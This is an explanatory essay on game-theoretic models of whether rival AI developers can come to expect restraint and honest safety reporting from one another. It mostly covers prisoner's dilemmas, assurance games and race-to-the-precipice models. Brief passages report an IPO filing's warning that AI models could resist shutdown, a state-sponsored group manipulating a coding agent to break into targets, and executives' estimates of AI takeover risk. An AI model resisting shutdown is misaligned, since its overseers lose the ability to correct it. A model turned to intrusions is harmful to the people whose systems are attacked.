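# Coordination among AI developers: shared expectations of restraint and honest reporting

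## Restraint and honest reporting among rival AI developers

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides how fast to go and how much to publish about what went wrong, based partly on what it guesses the others will do. A developer shows restraint when it forgoes or delays a step in development or release because of the risk, and accepts some competitive disadvantage as a result. It races when it develops as fast as it can, regardless of the state of its safety work. It reports honestly when it discloses capabilities, test results, safety failures and incidents accurately and promptly, even when they are embarrassing. Economists, researchers inside the companies and, more recently, chief executives have considered whether rivals can come to expect restraint and honesty from one another when no authority forces either.

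Two of those chief executives discussed it publicly at the annual Davos meeting in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints a fuller version of his answer from Robert Wright's newsletter. In it, he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

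On a separate panel, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, within one to two years, and he wished that Hassabis's guess of five to ten years were right. But he thought it very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

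The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, which they read as a sign that either company would gladly slow down if its competitors did too. Following Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, they attribute the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei. The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript and a second transcript at A Letter a Day attribute them to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little, since Amodei had said much the same a few minutes before.

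Amodei used "they" to mean "geopolitical adversaries". He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. So he doubted an agreement between countries but was optimistic about one between companies, though he did not say how it would work.

### What restraint and honesty cost

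The debate over that second kind of agreement predates the Davos panels. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then all at OpenAI, drew on that work in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and asked what would make companies more likely to cooperate. They first describe what a company gives up by being careful. Testing a system and studying its likely effects take money and time, and a careful developer will not build some lucrative systems at all. Reaching the market second may be a larger loss, because the first company to arrive can win customers who will later find it a nuisance to switch, and can secure hardware, data and researchers before they run short.

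Investors add to the pressure, as Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public illustrates. On October 26, 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns in the filing that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A developer in that position would still owe money for data centres while it held back a finished model for six months.

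It is still unclear how much a developer loses by coming second. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. If AI is such an industry, developers lose little by showing restraint, and much of the problem goes away. Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

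Honest reporting disadvantages a developer in a different way, because a customer who reads about its problems and risks may turn to a competitor whose record is no better but who has published less of it. Anthropic's filing is again an example. The risks it lists include an episode in September 2025 when, by the company's own account, it caught a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets, with a few successes. The company also told investors that AI models could "resist shutdown", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* recounts, and that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) led with the last of these.

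The filing is limited evidence of candour, because securities law requires companies to tell investors about their risks, and long lists of them are normal. Still, Anthropic's runs to 93 pages, compared with the 38 that Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives for SpaceX. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal business.

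Reporting failures honestly hurts a developer largely because people compare it with its rivals. A developer that is the only one to report its failures looks worse than the rest, but it would not look unusually careless if every developer reported theirs. How much a developer loses by showing restraint also depends on what its rivals do.

### Two games and what they need

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome. Two developers can both be racing, both wish that neither were, and still be in equilibrium, because either one would only fall behind if it slowed down alone.

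In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing lets a developer take the lead if its rival holds back and keep up if its rival races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both developers would prefer mutual restraint. If the game is played only once, even a developer certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, so its expectations about the rival don't affect its choice.

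In an assurance game, by contrast, a developer does best to show restraint if its rival does, though it still does best to race if its rival races. The game is also called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, so none of them wants to be left waiting for the stag. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer believes about the other.

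Transformer called the situation of the Davos executives a prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be an assurance game, and we can't tell which from what the executives say. Everybody is better off in both games if all developers pause, so a developer in either one could truthfully tell an interviewer that it favours a pause by everybody. Once its rivals have actually stopped, a developer in an assurance game stops too, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma carries on and takes the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival while risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, but once risk is high it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they are right, the same two companies could move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as their models grow more dangerous.

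A 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues already distinguished the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, mostly in footnotes. Jon Elster's older definition of a collective action problem required that each party gain by refusing to cooperate "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues replaced those words with "given what we expect others will do". The new wording includes assurance games such as the stag hunt, in which a group can be stuck only because its members expect the worst of each other. They also pointed out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, since a party that cheats can expect retaliation later. They judged the stag hunt easier to solve because any change of payoffs or beliefs that gets people out of a prisoner's dilemma would also get them out of a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

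Even in an assurance game, two developers who are both willing to show restraint may end up racing. Suppose that developers A and B would each restrain themselves if sure of the other, and that each has privately learned this about the other. A may still suspect that B does not know that A is willing. A should then expect B to race as a precaution, and so A races too. Doubt one level further up (does B know that A knows?) can have the same effect. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

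Public occasions readily create common knowledge, because everyone present sees everyone else listening. The Davos panels, however, made it common knowledge only that two men had said certain things. Wright remarked that Hassabis's answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all his competitors to agree any time soon. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody.

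Expecting a rival to hold back is also different from thinking that it ought to. Amodei's case for withholding chips from China rests entirely on the expectation that developers short of chips would go more slowly, whatever they had promised or thought right. Hassabis, by contrast, thinks the world should agree on minimum standards but described international cooperation as "a little bit tricky at the moment". A developer setting its own speed considers what it expects rivals to do. Beliefs about what rivals ought to do have a less direct effect. Employees who think their company owes the world some caution may resign if it shows none, and customers may leave. The risk of these losses discourages racing and so gives rivals a reason to expect less of it. An expectation that rests on a chip shortage has no such support and lapses when the chips arrive. To coordinate developers, expectations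 must also be shared, meaning that developers hold them and know that the others do too.

### The argument of 2019

In most industries that reward speed, competition does not drive companies to make dangerous products. Askell and colleagues give the example of pharmaceuticals, where getting to market early is worth a great deal. They attribute this to regulation, liability and wary customers, which have raised the minimum level of safety. They expected all three to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators and even the developer may be unable to measure it. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for.

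With the floor that low, competition pushes developers to cut safety work. When one developer does so to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others make cuts to recover. They end up in about the same order as if all had been careful, but each has a riskier system. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile.

"Cooperation" in this argument means maintaining an acceptable level of safety investment while competing on everything else. Whether a developer cooperates depends on how likely it thinks a rival is to cooperate, and on how much it values each of the four possible outcomes (both cooperate, neither does, only the developer does, or only the rival does). Five factors that make cooperation more likely follow from this. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter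 account for the public, gives examples of these factors.

| Factor | A developer is likelier to cooperate when it | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | thinks it more probable that rivals will cooperate | Developers disclose what they invest in safety and commit publicly to a high standard |
| Shared upside | expects more from cooperation by all | Fraud and risk staff from different companies compare methods at joint events |
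| Low exposure | expects to lose less if it cooperates and rivals do not | EU rules on lead solder: a manufacturer that ignores them does its competitors little harm |
| Low advantage | expects to gain less by defecting while rivals cooperate | A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that fits few devices |
| Shared downside | expects worse if nobody cooperates | After the Three Mile Island accident the nuclear industry created and funded its own inspectorate |

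Trust is a belief, and the other four factors concern what is at stake, but they affect one another. If my rival has less to gain by racing, I have more reason to trust it, and if I trust it more, careful development looks more worthwhile. Askell and colleagues conclude that trust tends to spiral upward or downward, and that some forgiveness is useful because a single misread action can otherwise start a downward spiral. They also conclude that what a developer discloses about its intentions and actions can decide whether others cooperate with it. Honest reporting is therefore one of the burdens developers would like one another to accept, and also how they learn whether anyone is accepting the others.

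The examples are less encouraging than they first appear. The solder rule is a law, and the nuclear inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, works under an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. Askell and colleagues themselves suggest that this may be why it has done better than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The USB standard needs no enforcement, but only because a manufacturer that departs from it immediately hurts itself. An AI developer that skimps on safety, by contrast, may release its product sooner and go years without an accident.

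Anthropic's 2026 filing provides evidence on some of the factors in a developer's own words. The company recognizes a shared downside, warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. It shows less trust, since it also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. On exposure, Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. He also takes it to mean that the company will limit its development to the speed that safety work allows only if the whole industry does. This is one commentator's reading of a document that lawyers wrote for investors, but it fits the pattern of 2019 fairly well, in which a company sees the common danger but will not be the first to hold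 back.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge their simplifications. They treat cooperation as all or nothing, although a developer can be somewhat careful. They assume that companies defect on purpose, but some may fail to foresee the effects of small safety budgets. They treat companies as motivated only by profit, though they do not believe this and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Perhaps the most consequential assumption is that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. In practice, an agreement to develop responsibly may be so vague that nobody can tell a breach from a difference of opinion.

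A change in what developers expect of each other can change what they do, depending largely on the payoffs. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it never does, but in an assurance game it does once the expected chance of a rival's restraint is high enough. The resulting conduct can in turn sustain those expectations, depending partly on whether and when rivals learn of it. A developer that restrains itself in secret gives its rivals no reason to expect more restraint, and a rival that learns of a breach only a year later will have spent that year trusting a competitor that was already racing.

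## How a developer's choice depends on what it expects of its rivals

A numerical example of an assurance game between two developers shows how confident each must be that the other will restrain before restraint is its better choice. Each developer gets 10 if both restrain and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. These payoffs can represent profit or anything else a developer cares about, including avoiding a disaster.

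| What the developer earns | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it restrains | 10 | 1 |
| If it races | 8 | 5 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint then earns an average of 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p, and racing earns 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, the break-even belief. The developer does better to restrain itself if p is higher than this and to race if p is lower. A developer that puts the chance at 60% thinks its rival will probably hold back, but it still races because racing earns 6.8 on average and restraint earns 6.4.

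If its rival races, the developer gets 4 less from restraint than from racing (1 instead of 5). If its rival shows restraint, the developer gets 2 less from racing than from restraint. The break-even belief is 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3, so it depends on all four payoffs. It drops to 1/2 if either the payoff from joint restraint or the lone restrainer's payoff rises by 2, or if either the lone racer's payoff or the payoff from joint racing falls by 2. These four changes and trust, which is p itself, are the factors that Askell and colleagues listed in 2019.

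Changing the payoff for racing alone can also change the type of game. If that payoff is 11 instead of 8, racing earns 5 + 6p, which is more than 1 + 9p for every possible p. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and no belief about the rival makes restraint the better choice. If the payoff is 5, perhaps because customers leave a company that races alone, racing earns 5 whatever the rival does, and the break-even belief falls to 4/9.

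More rivals make restraint harder. Suppose there are five developers. A developer that restrains earns 10 if all four rivals also restrain and 1 otherwise, while a developer that races still earns 8 if all four restrain and 5 otherwise. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four rivals restrain is above 2/3. If the rivals choose independently and are equally likely to restrain, each must do so with a probability of at least about 0.90, because 0.90⁴ is roughly 2/3. If each restrained with a probability of only 2/3, all four would do so about one time in five.

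This result depends heavily on the four rivals choosing independently. If they always made the same choice, say because they all followed the same regulator, 2/3 would be enough again. The assumption that a single racer undoes the benefit of everyone else's restraint is also too strong, since a developer two years behind the others may not matter much.

### The safer bet

Mutual restraint is the better equilibrium for both developers in the example, but racing is the safer choice for a developer that knows nothing about its rival. If it assumes the rival is equally likely to show restraint or race, it expects to earn 5.5 from restraint and 6.5 from racing. Game theorists call an equilibrium of a symmetric two-by-two game risk-dominant when its action does better against a rival that is equally likely to choose either action. Mutual racing is therefore risk-dominant whenever the break-even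 belief is above one half. Racing also has the better worst case, since it always earns at least 5, while restraint can earn as little as 1.

Lowering the lone racer's payoff can make restraint the safer, or risk-dominant, choice without changing the kind of game. If the payoff falls from 8 to 6, neither choice is safer, and at 5, restraint is safer. A developer with no idea what its rival will do would then choose restraint. In practice, developers usually have some idea what to expect.

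### Safety as a matter of degree

Most developers choose among degrees of caution, not just between complete caution and none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became the 2016 article, lets each developer pick any level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each developer also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The developer with the highest score wins the race to build the first true AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

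In the model, a developer gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the developer doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) applied the model to companies in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They read an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a developer regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

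Armstrong and colleagues worked out what developers would do under three information conditions. In the simplest, no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose a developer reduces its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es to it, so the reduction gains it εes/µ. But with n developers, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε. The developer stops reducing safety when es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of developers or the enmity e between them rises.

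If each developer knows its own capability but not the others', the less capable ones take the risks. A developer of capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at full safety (s = 1), where n is the number of developers and e is their enmity, meaning how much each would mind a rival winning.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two developers matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second developer has to set its own safety Δ lower. It then gets s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so a leader any safer than that would tempt the second developer to undercut it. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

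Averaging over all the capabilities that developers might have gives the risk of disaster.

| What developers know | Risk when cutting corners gains a lot (low µ) | Risk otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

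Some values are easier to read than the formulas:

| Developers | µ | Enmity | Risk knowing nothing | Risk knowing own capability | Risk knowing everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when developers don't know where they stand, because they then have little reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and on µ. With private knowledge, a winner that cut corners must be weak, which is possible only if all the developers are weak, and that quickly becomes rare as µ rises. With public knowledge, one close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners, and close rivals stay fairly common. Learning what rivals can do therefore raises the danger at full enmity and a high µ, but can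 reduce it at lower enmity and a low µ.

The p of the two-developer example has no role in this model. Each developer correctly anticipates how its rivals will choose, and the model has only one solution for each information condition, so more trust alone would change nothing. Armstrong and colleagues looked instead to lower enmity, fewer competitors and agreements to leave the equilibrium.

Bova and colleagues examined one way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" under which developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and developers mind the donation 40% as much as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. The leader that was 0.3 ahead would then choose a safety of 0.48 instead of 0.3, but the race would still be dangerous.

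### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a parameter m that they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model reduces to the older one.

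The finding about information depends on how much luck affects the race. When developers learn one another's capabilities, they may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, this public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, where each developer knows only its own capabilities, only when m is above about 6. Below that, a developer with a narrow lead gains so little by cutting corners that it mostly doesn't, and neither does its rival. It is still at least as safe for developers to know nobody's capabilities as for each to know only its own.

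Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with arms races between states. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, which privately believed itself far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Honest figures might have prevented that race. In the case of Sputnik, public information sped up a race instead. The 1957 launch showed that the two countries were close, and Washington hurried its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are a weak test of it.

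Publishing AI capabilities could be dangerous when developers are close together and the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each new frontier model is largely an iteration of earlier ones. But both models assume a point after which a lead is permanent, and AI development may not have one. They also cover only knowledge of capabilities, and not what happens when a developer publishes its safety failures, which is a large part of honest reporting.

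In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension that may matter more for AI, the loser's carelessness can cause one too, as it would when several companies release powerful systems. Each developer then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence looked extremely unstable, because any party could too easily break out of the agreement and would fear that others might. Hunter Ash, a commentator on social media, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a good model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, he said, but people worried about safety think that building the AI is the same act as firing it. He argued that the deterrence math fails unless the chance of doom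 is "well north of 50%". A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes both men and disagrees with them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a more formal case for racing. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I, and with probability π the system is safe and worth V. Otherwise it does damage D to both players. If the winner takes everything, leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and following is worth −(1 − π)D. The damage term is the same in both expressions, so a player prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

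With a cost of 10, a safety of 0.8 and damage of 100, that happens once the system is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy at an expected loss. If the damage is 1,000 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Tan proposes liability for the damage and sharing of the prize. If the follower got half of V, there would be no reward for being first.

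The algebra is right, but it compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges this, treating the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice". This puts the developer in the right-hand column of the two-developer example, where racing is also best in an assurance game. Tan could therefore be describing an assurance game stuck in its bad equilibrium. In the suicide region, both players would rather that neither deployed.

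The philosophy teacher's model includes the missing case, in which neither side builds superintelligence and both get 0. A side that builds it alone has a probability q of losing control. It gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). The shared loss no longer cancels out of the comparison, because holding back avoids it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold and an assurance game when q is above it.

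If doom is only as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because that matters only to a developer that expects its rival to build, and that developer races in either game.

Other papers reach similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that its game becomes one of coordination when the cost of misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also suggests that shared risks could make cooperation possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage,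 as the case for racing assumes, then a race for it risks war between great powers and loss of control, so states that put survival first should want mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause to maximise safety. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give an assurance game when the catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. In such a game, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Below that range each state races whatever the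 other does, and above it each pauses regardless.

Suppose one state is well ahead, with a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a win is good, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, whatever each expects the other to do, so no assurance from the leader would persuade the laggard to pause.

The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also makes pausing rather attractive by assuming that a state that pauses is perfectly safe and can still win. Even without that assumption, a shared loss can produce an assurance game if it is large enough. Whether it is large enough is an empirical question.

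Most of the players in these models are states. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, includes private companies and warns that without intervention development may become a prisoner's dilemma. A company that loses the race usually loses profits, not its independence, so it risks less than a state does by showing restraint. But its shareholders can't lose more than their investment, however bad the disaster, so a company run strictly for them would set D too low. Its executives may also consider their own lives and their families', so the same company could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depending on who makes the decision.

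### When developers disagree about the danger

So far both developers have faced the same payoffs. Suppose now that both think doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, but one puts the probability of doom at 5% and the other at 20%. The less worried developer expects to gain by building alone, so it races whatever it expects of its rival. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but if it knows its rival's estimate, it knows the rival will race, so it races too. The less worried developer is in a prisoner's dilemma and the more worried one is in an assurance game, and the only equilibrium is that both race.

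Reassuring the worried developer would not help here, because there is nothing to reassure it about. Evidence of danger might help if it raised the other developer's estimate above 10%. When developers don't know one another's estimates, each has to guess whether its rival's is above that threshold, and that guess becomes part of p. Roussel and colleagues expect such differences in belief to matter but leave them to future work.

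Developers can also disagree about whose system is more dangerous. When a developer thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first, equal to the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in probability. If the developer puts those probabilities at 0.9 and 0.8, the premium is 10 for damage of 100, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example, and 100 for damage of 1,000. The more damage a developer fears, the stronger its reason to hurry, and two rivals can both have this reason because each can believe its own system is safer. Tan sees this reasoning in the justifications that Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have given for competing. The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy, so a developer convinced that its rival will hold back does not have this reason to go first.

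Executives' estimates of the risk do not settle the question. The philosophy teacher reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and that Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". A 10% risk is at the threshold if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and well above it if doom is 99 times as bad. "Not zero" could be on either side. One reader of the post remarked that someone hoping superintelligence will cure ageing might value victory very highly, which would raise the threshold again. Stated estimates of the danger can be cheap talk too, because a developer that intends to race gains if its rival believes it is frightened enough to stop.

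## How a belief about rivals can make itself true

Suppose two developers face the assurance game every six months, and each judges its rival by past conduct. The payoffs are 10 each for joint restraint, 5 each for joint racing, 8 for racing alone and 1 for restraining alone. Each developer begins 70% confident that the other will restrain, as if it had seen restraint in 7 of 10 earlier periods. That is above the break-even belief of 2/3, so both restrain. Each has now counted restraint in 8 of 11 periods, and its confidence rises to 73%. After ten such periods, it is 85%.

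Now suppose each company starts by giving its rival a 60% chance of restraint. That is below break-even, so both race. Each company's estimate falls to 6 in 11 after the first period and to 30% after ten. An executive at either company could truthfully say that experience had taught her not to count on her rival's restraint, but the rival began racing because it had the same mild doubts about her company.

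A developer acts on its belief about its rival. The rival sees what the developer does, revises its own belief, and acts on that in turn. A belief is self-fulfilling when it leads people to act in ways that make it true. In an assurance game, both "they will restrain" and "they will race" can be self-fulfilling, and the break-even belief is the dividing line between them. The learning rule used here, which game theorists call fictitious play, is crude, since real developers also hear about each other's plans and give more weight to recent events. But most rules by which restraint raises confidence and racing lowers it would lead to the same two outcomes.

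### Train robbers, bank runs and telephone calls

The philosopher William James described the hopeful version in his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*. He argued that an army, a ship or an athletic team exists only because each member does his own duty while trusting the others to do theirs. He called this trust "precursive faith" because it comes before any result that could justify it.

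His example of a group without this faith is a train robbery. A few robbers can loot a whole train of passengers who are each brave enough to resist, because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger expected the others to rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. The robbers also depend on faith in one another, so such faith helps any group that has it, whatever the group's aims.

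The sociologist Robert Merton named the pessimistic version in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but its depositors hear a rumour that it isn't and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Merton also described nations that believe war is inevitable and respond to each other's "defensive" preparations until the growing stockpiles help cause it. He noted that whoever made the prediction then cites the outcome as proof that they were right from the beginning.

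Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. In an assurance game, a belief about what a rival will do may start out neither true nor false, because the rival's choice still depends on what it comes to expect.

Merton doubted that education or goodwill could break such circles, but he thought institutions could. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended business in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year did in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits, the average fell to 28. The comparison is rough, since Congress passed other banking laws at the same time and thousands of weak banks had already closed. Still, insurance would help, because an insured depositor loses nothing by leaving his money in the bank while others run, so he needn't guess what they will do. The equivalent for the two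 developers would be to raise the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 5. The break-even belief would then fall to zero, and even a developer certain that its rival won't hold back would do at least as well by holding back itself.

Merton also reported fears that did not come true. He and Patricia Salter studied a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were black and half white. One in five white residents had expected serious trouble, and only one in 25 had expected relations to run smoothly. Three-quarters of the most apprehensive later said that black and white residents got along fairly well. Because they lived side by side, they saw how their neighbours behaved despite their fears. A developer that races out of fear has less chance to find out that it was wrong, because it never sees how its rival would have responded to restraint.

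In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how an expectation can last. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back, and each kept to it because he expected the other to. Lewis called such a regularity a convention if people could have settled on a different one and all of this was common knowledge among them.

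Lewis also required that people who follow a convention want the others to follow it too. Mutual restraint meets this condition, since a developer that shows restraint earns 10 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival races. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, but it fails the condition because a developer that races would earn 8 instead of 5 if its rival stopped. Developers would therefore have reason to object when a rival breaks a convention of restraint, but not when a rival stops racing.

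### How much must each know about the other?

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how strict a requirement common knowledge can be. In an adapted version, two developers initially think the next generation of models is equally likely to be fairly safe or very dangerous. If it is fairly safe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and race. If it is very dangerous, they are in the assurance game with a break-even belief of 2/3. Only developer A runs the test for danger. If the test finds it, A's computer automatically warns B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is.

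If B hears nothing, it races, because the models are then almost certainly fairly safe. Now suppose A has sent its warning but received no confirmation. Either the warning was lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (a 0.99% chance, since the warning had to arrive first). A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and will race. A's confidence that B will hold back is at most just under 50%, well short of the 2/3 A needs to hold back itself, so A races too, even though it knows about the danger.

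B is in the same position if it has received the warning, sent its confirmation and heard nothing more. A probably never got the confirmation, and in that case A races, so B races too. The same argument works for any number of messages. After a hundred of them, both developers know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but they still race.

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way after a long exchange. The result depends on the endless confirmations. If A could send a single warning and the system allowed no reply, A would be 99% sure that B had received it, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium. The result also depends on the payoffs. If the break-even belief were 4/9, a confidence of just under 50% would be enough. A public announcement avoids the chain of confirmations, as does an open letter whose signatories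 can all see one another's names.

### Slight doubts about the payoffs

Developers can also fail to coordinate because each is slightly unsure what is at stake. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analysed such doubt in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Applying their idea to the two developers means adding an amount x to whatever a developer earns by restraining, to represent the value it places on not adding to the danger. In the original example, x is 0. If x is above 4, restraint is best even against a rival that races, and if x is below −2, racing is best even against a rival that restrains. Between these values, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria if x is common knowledge.

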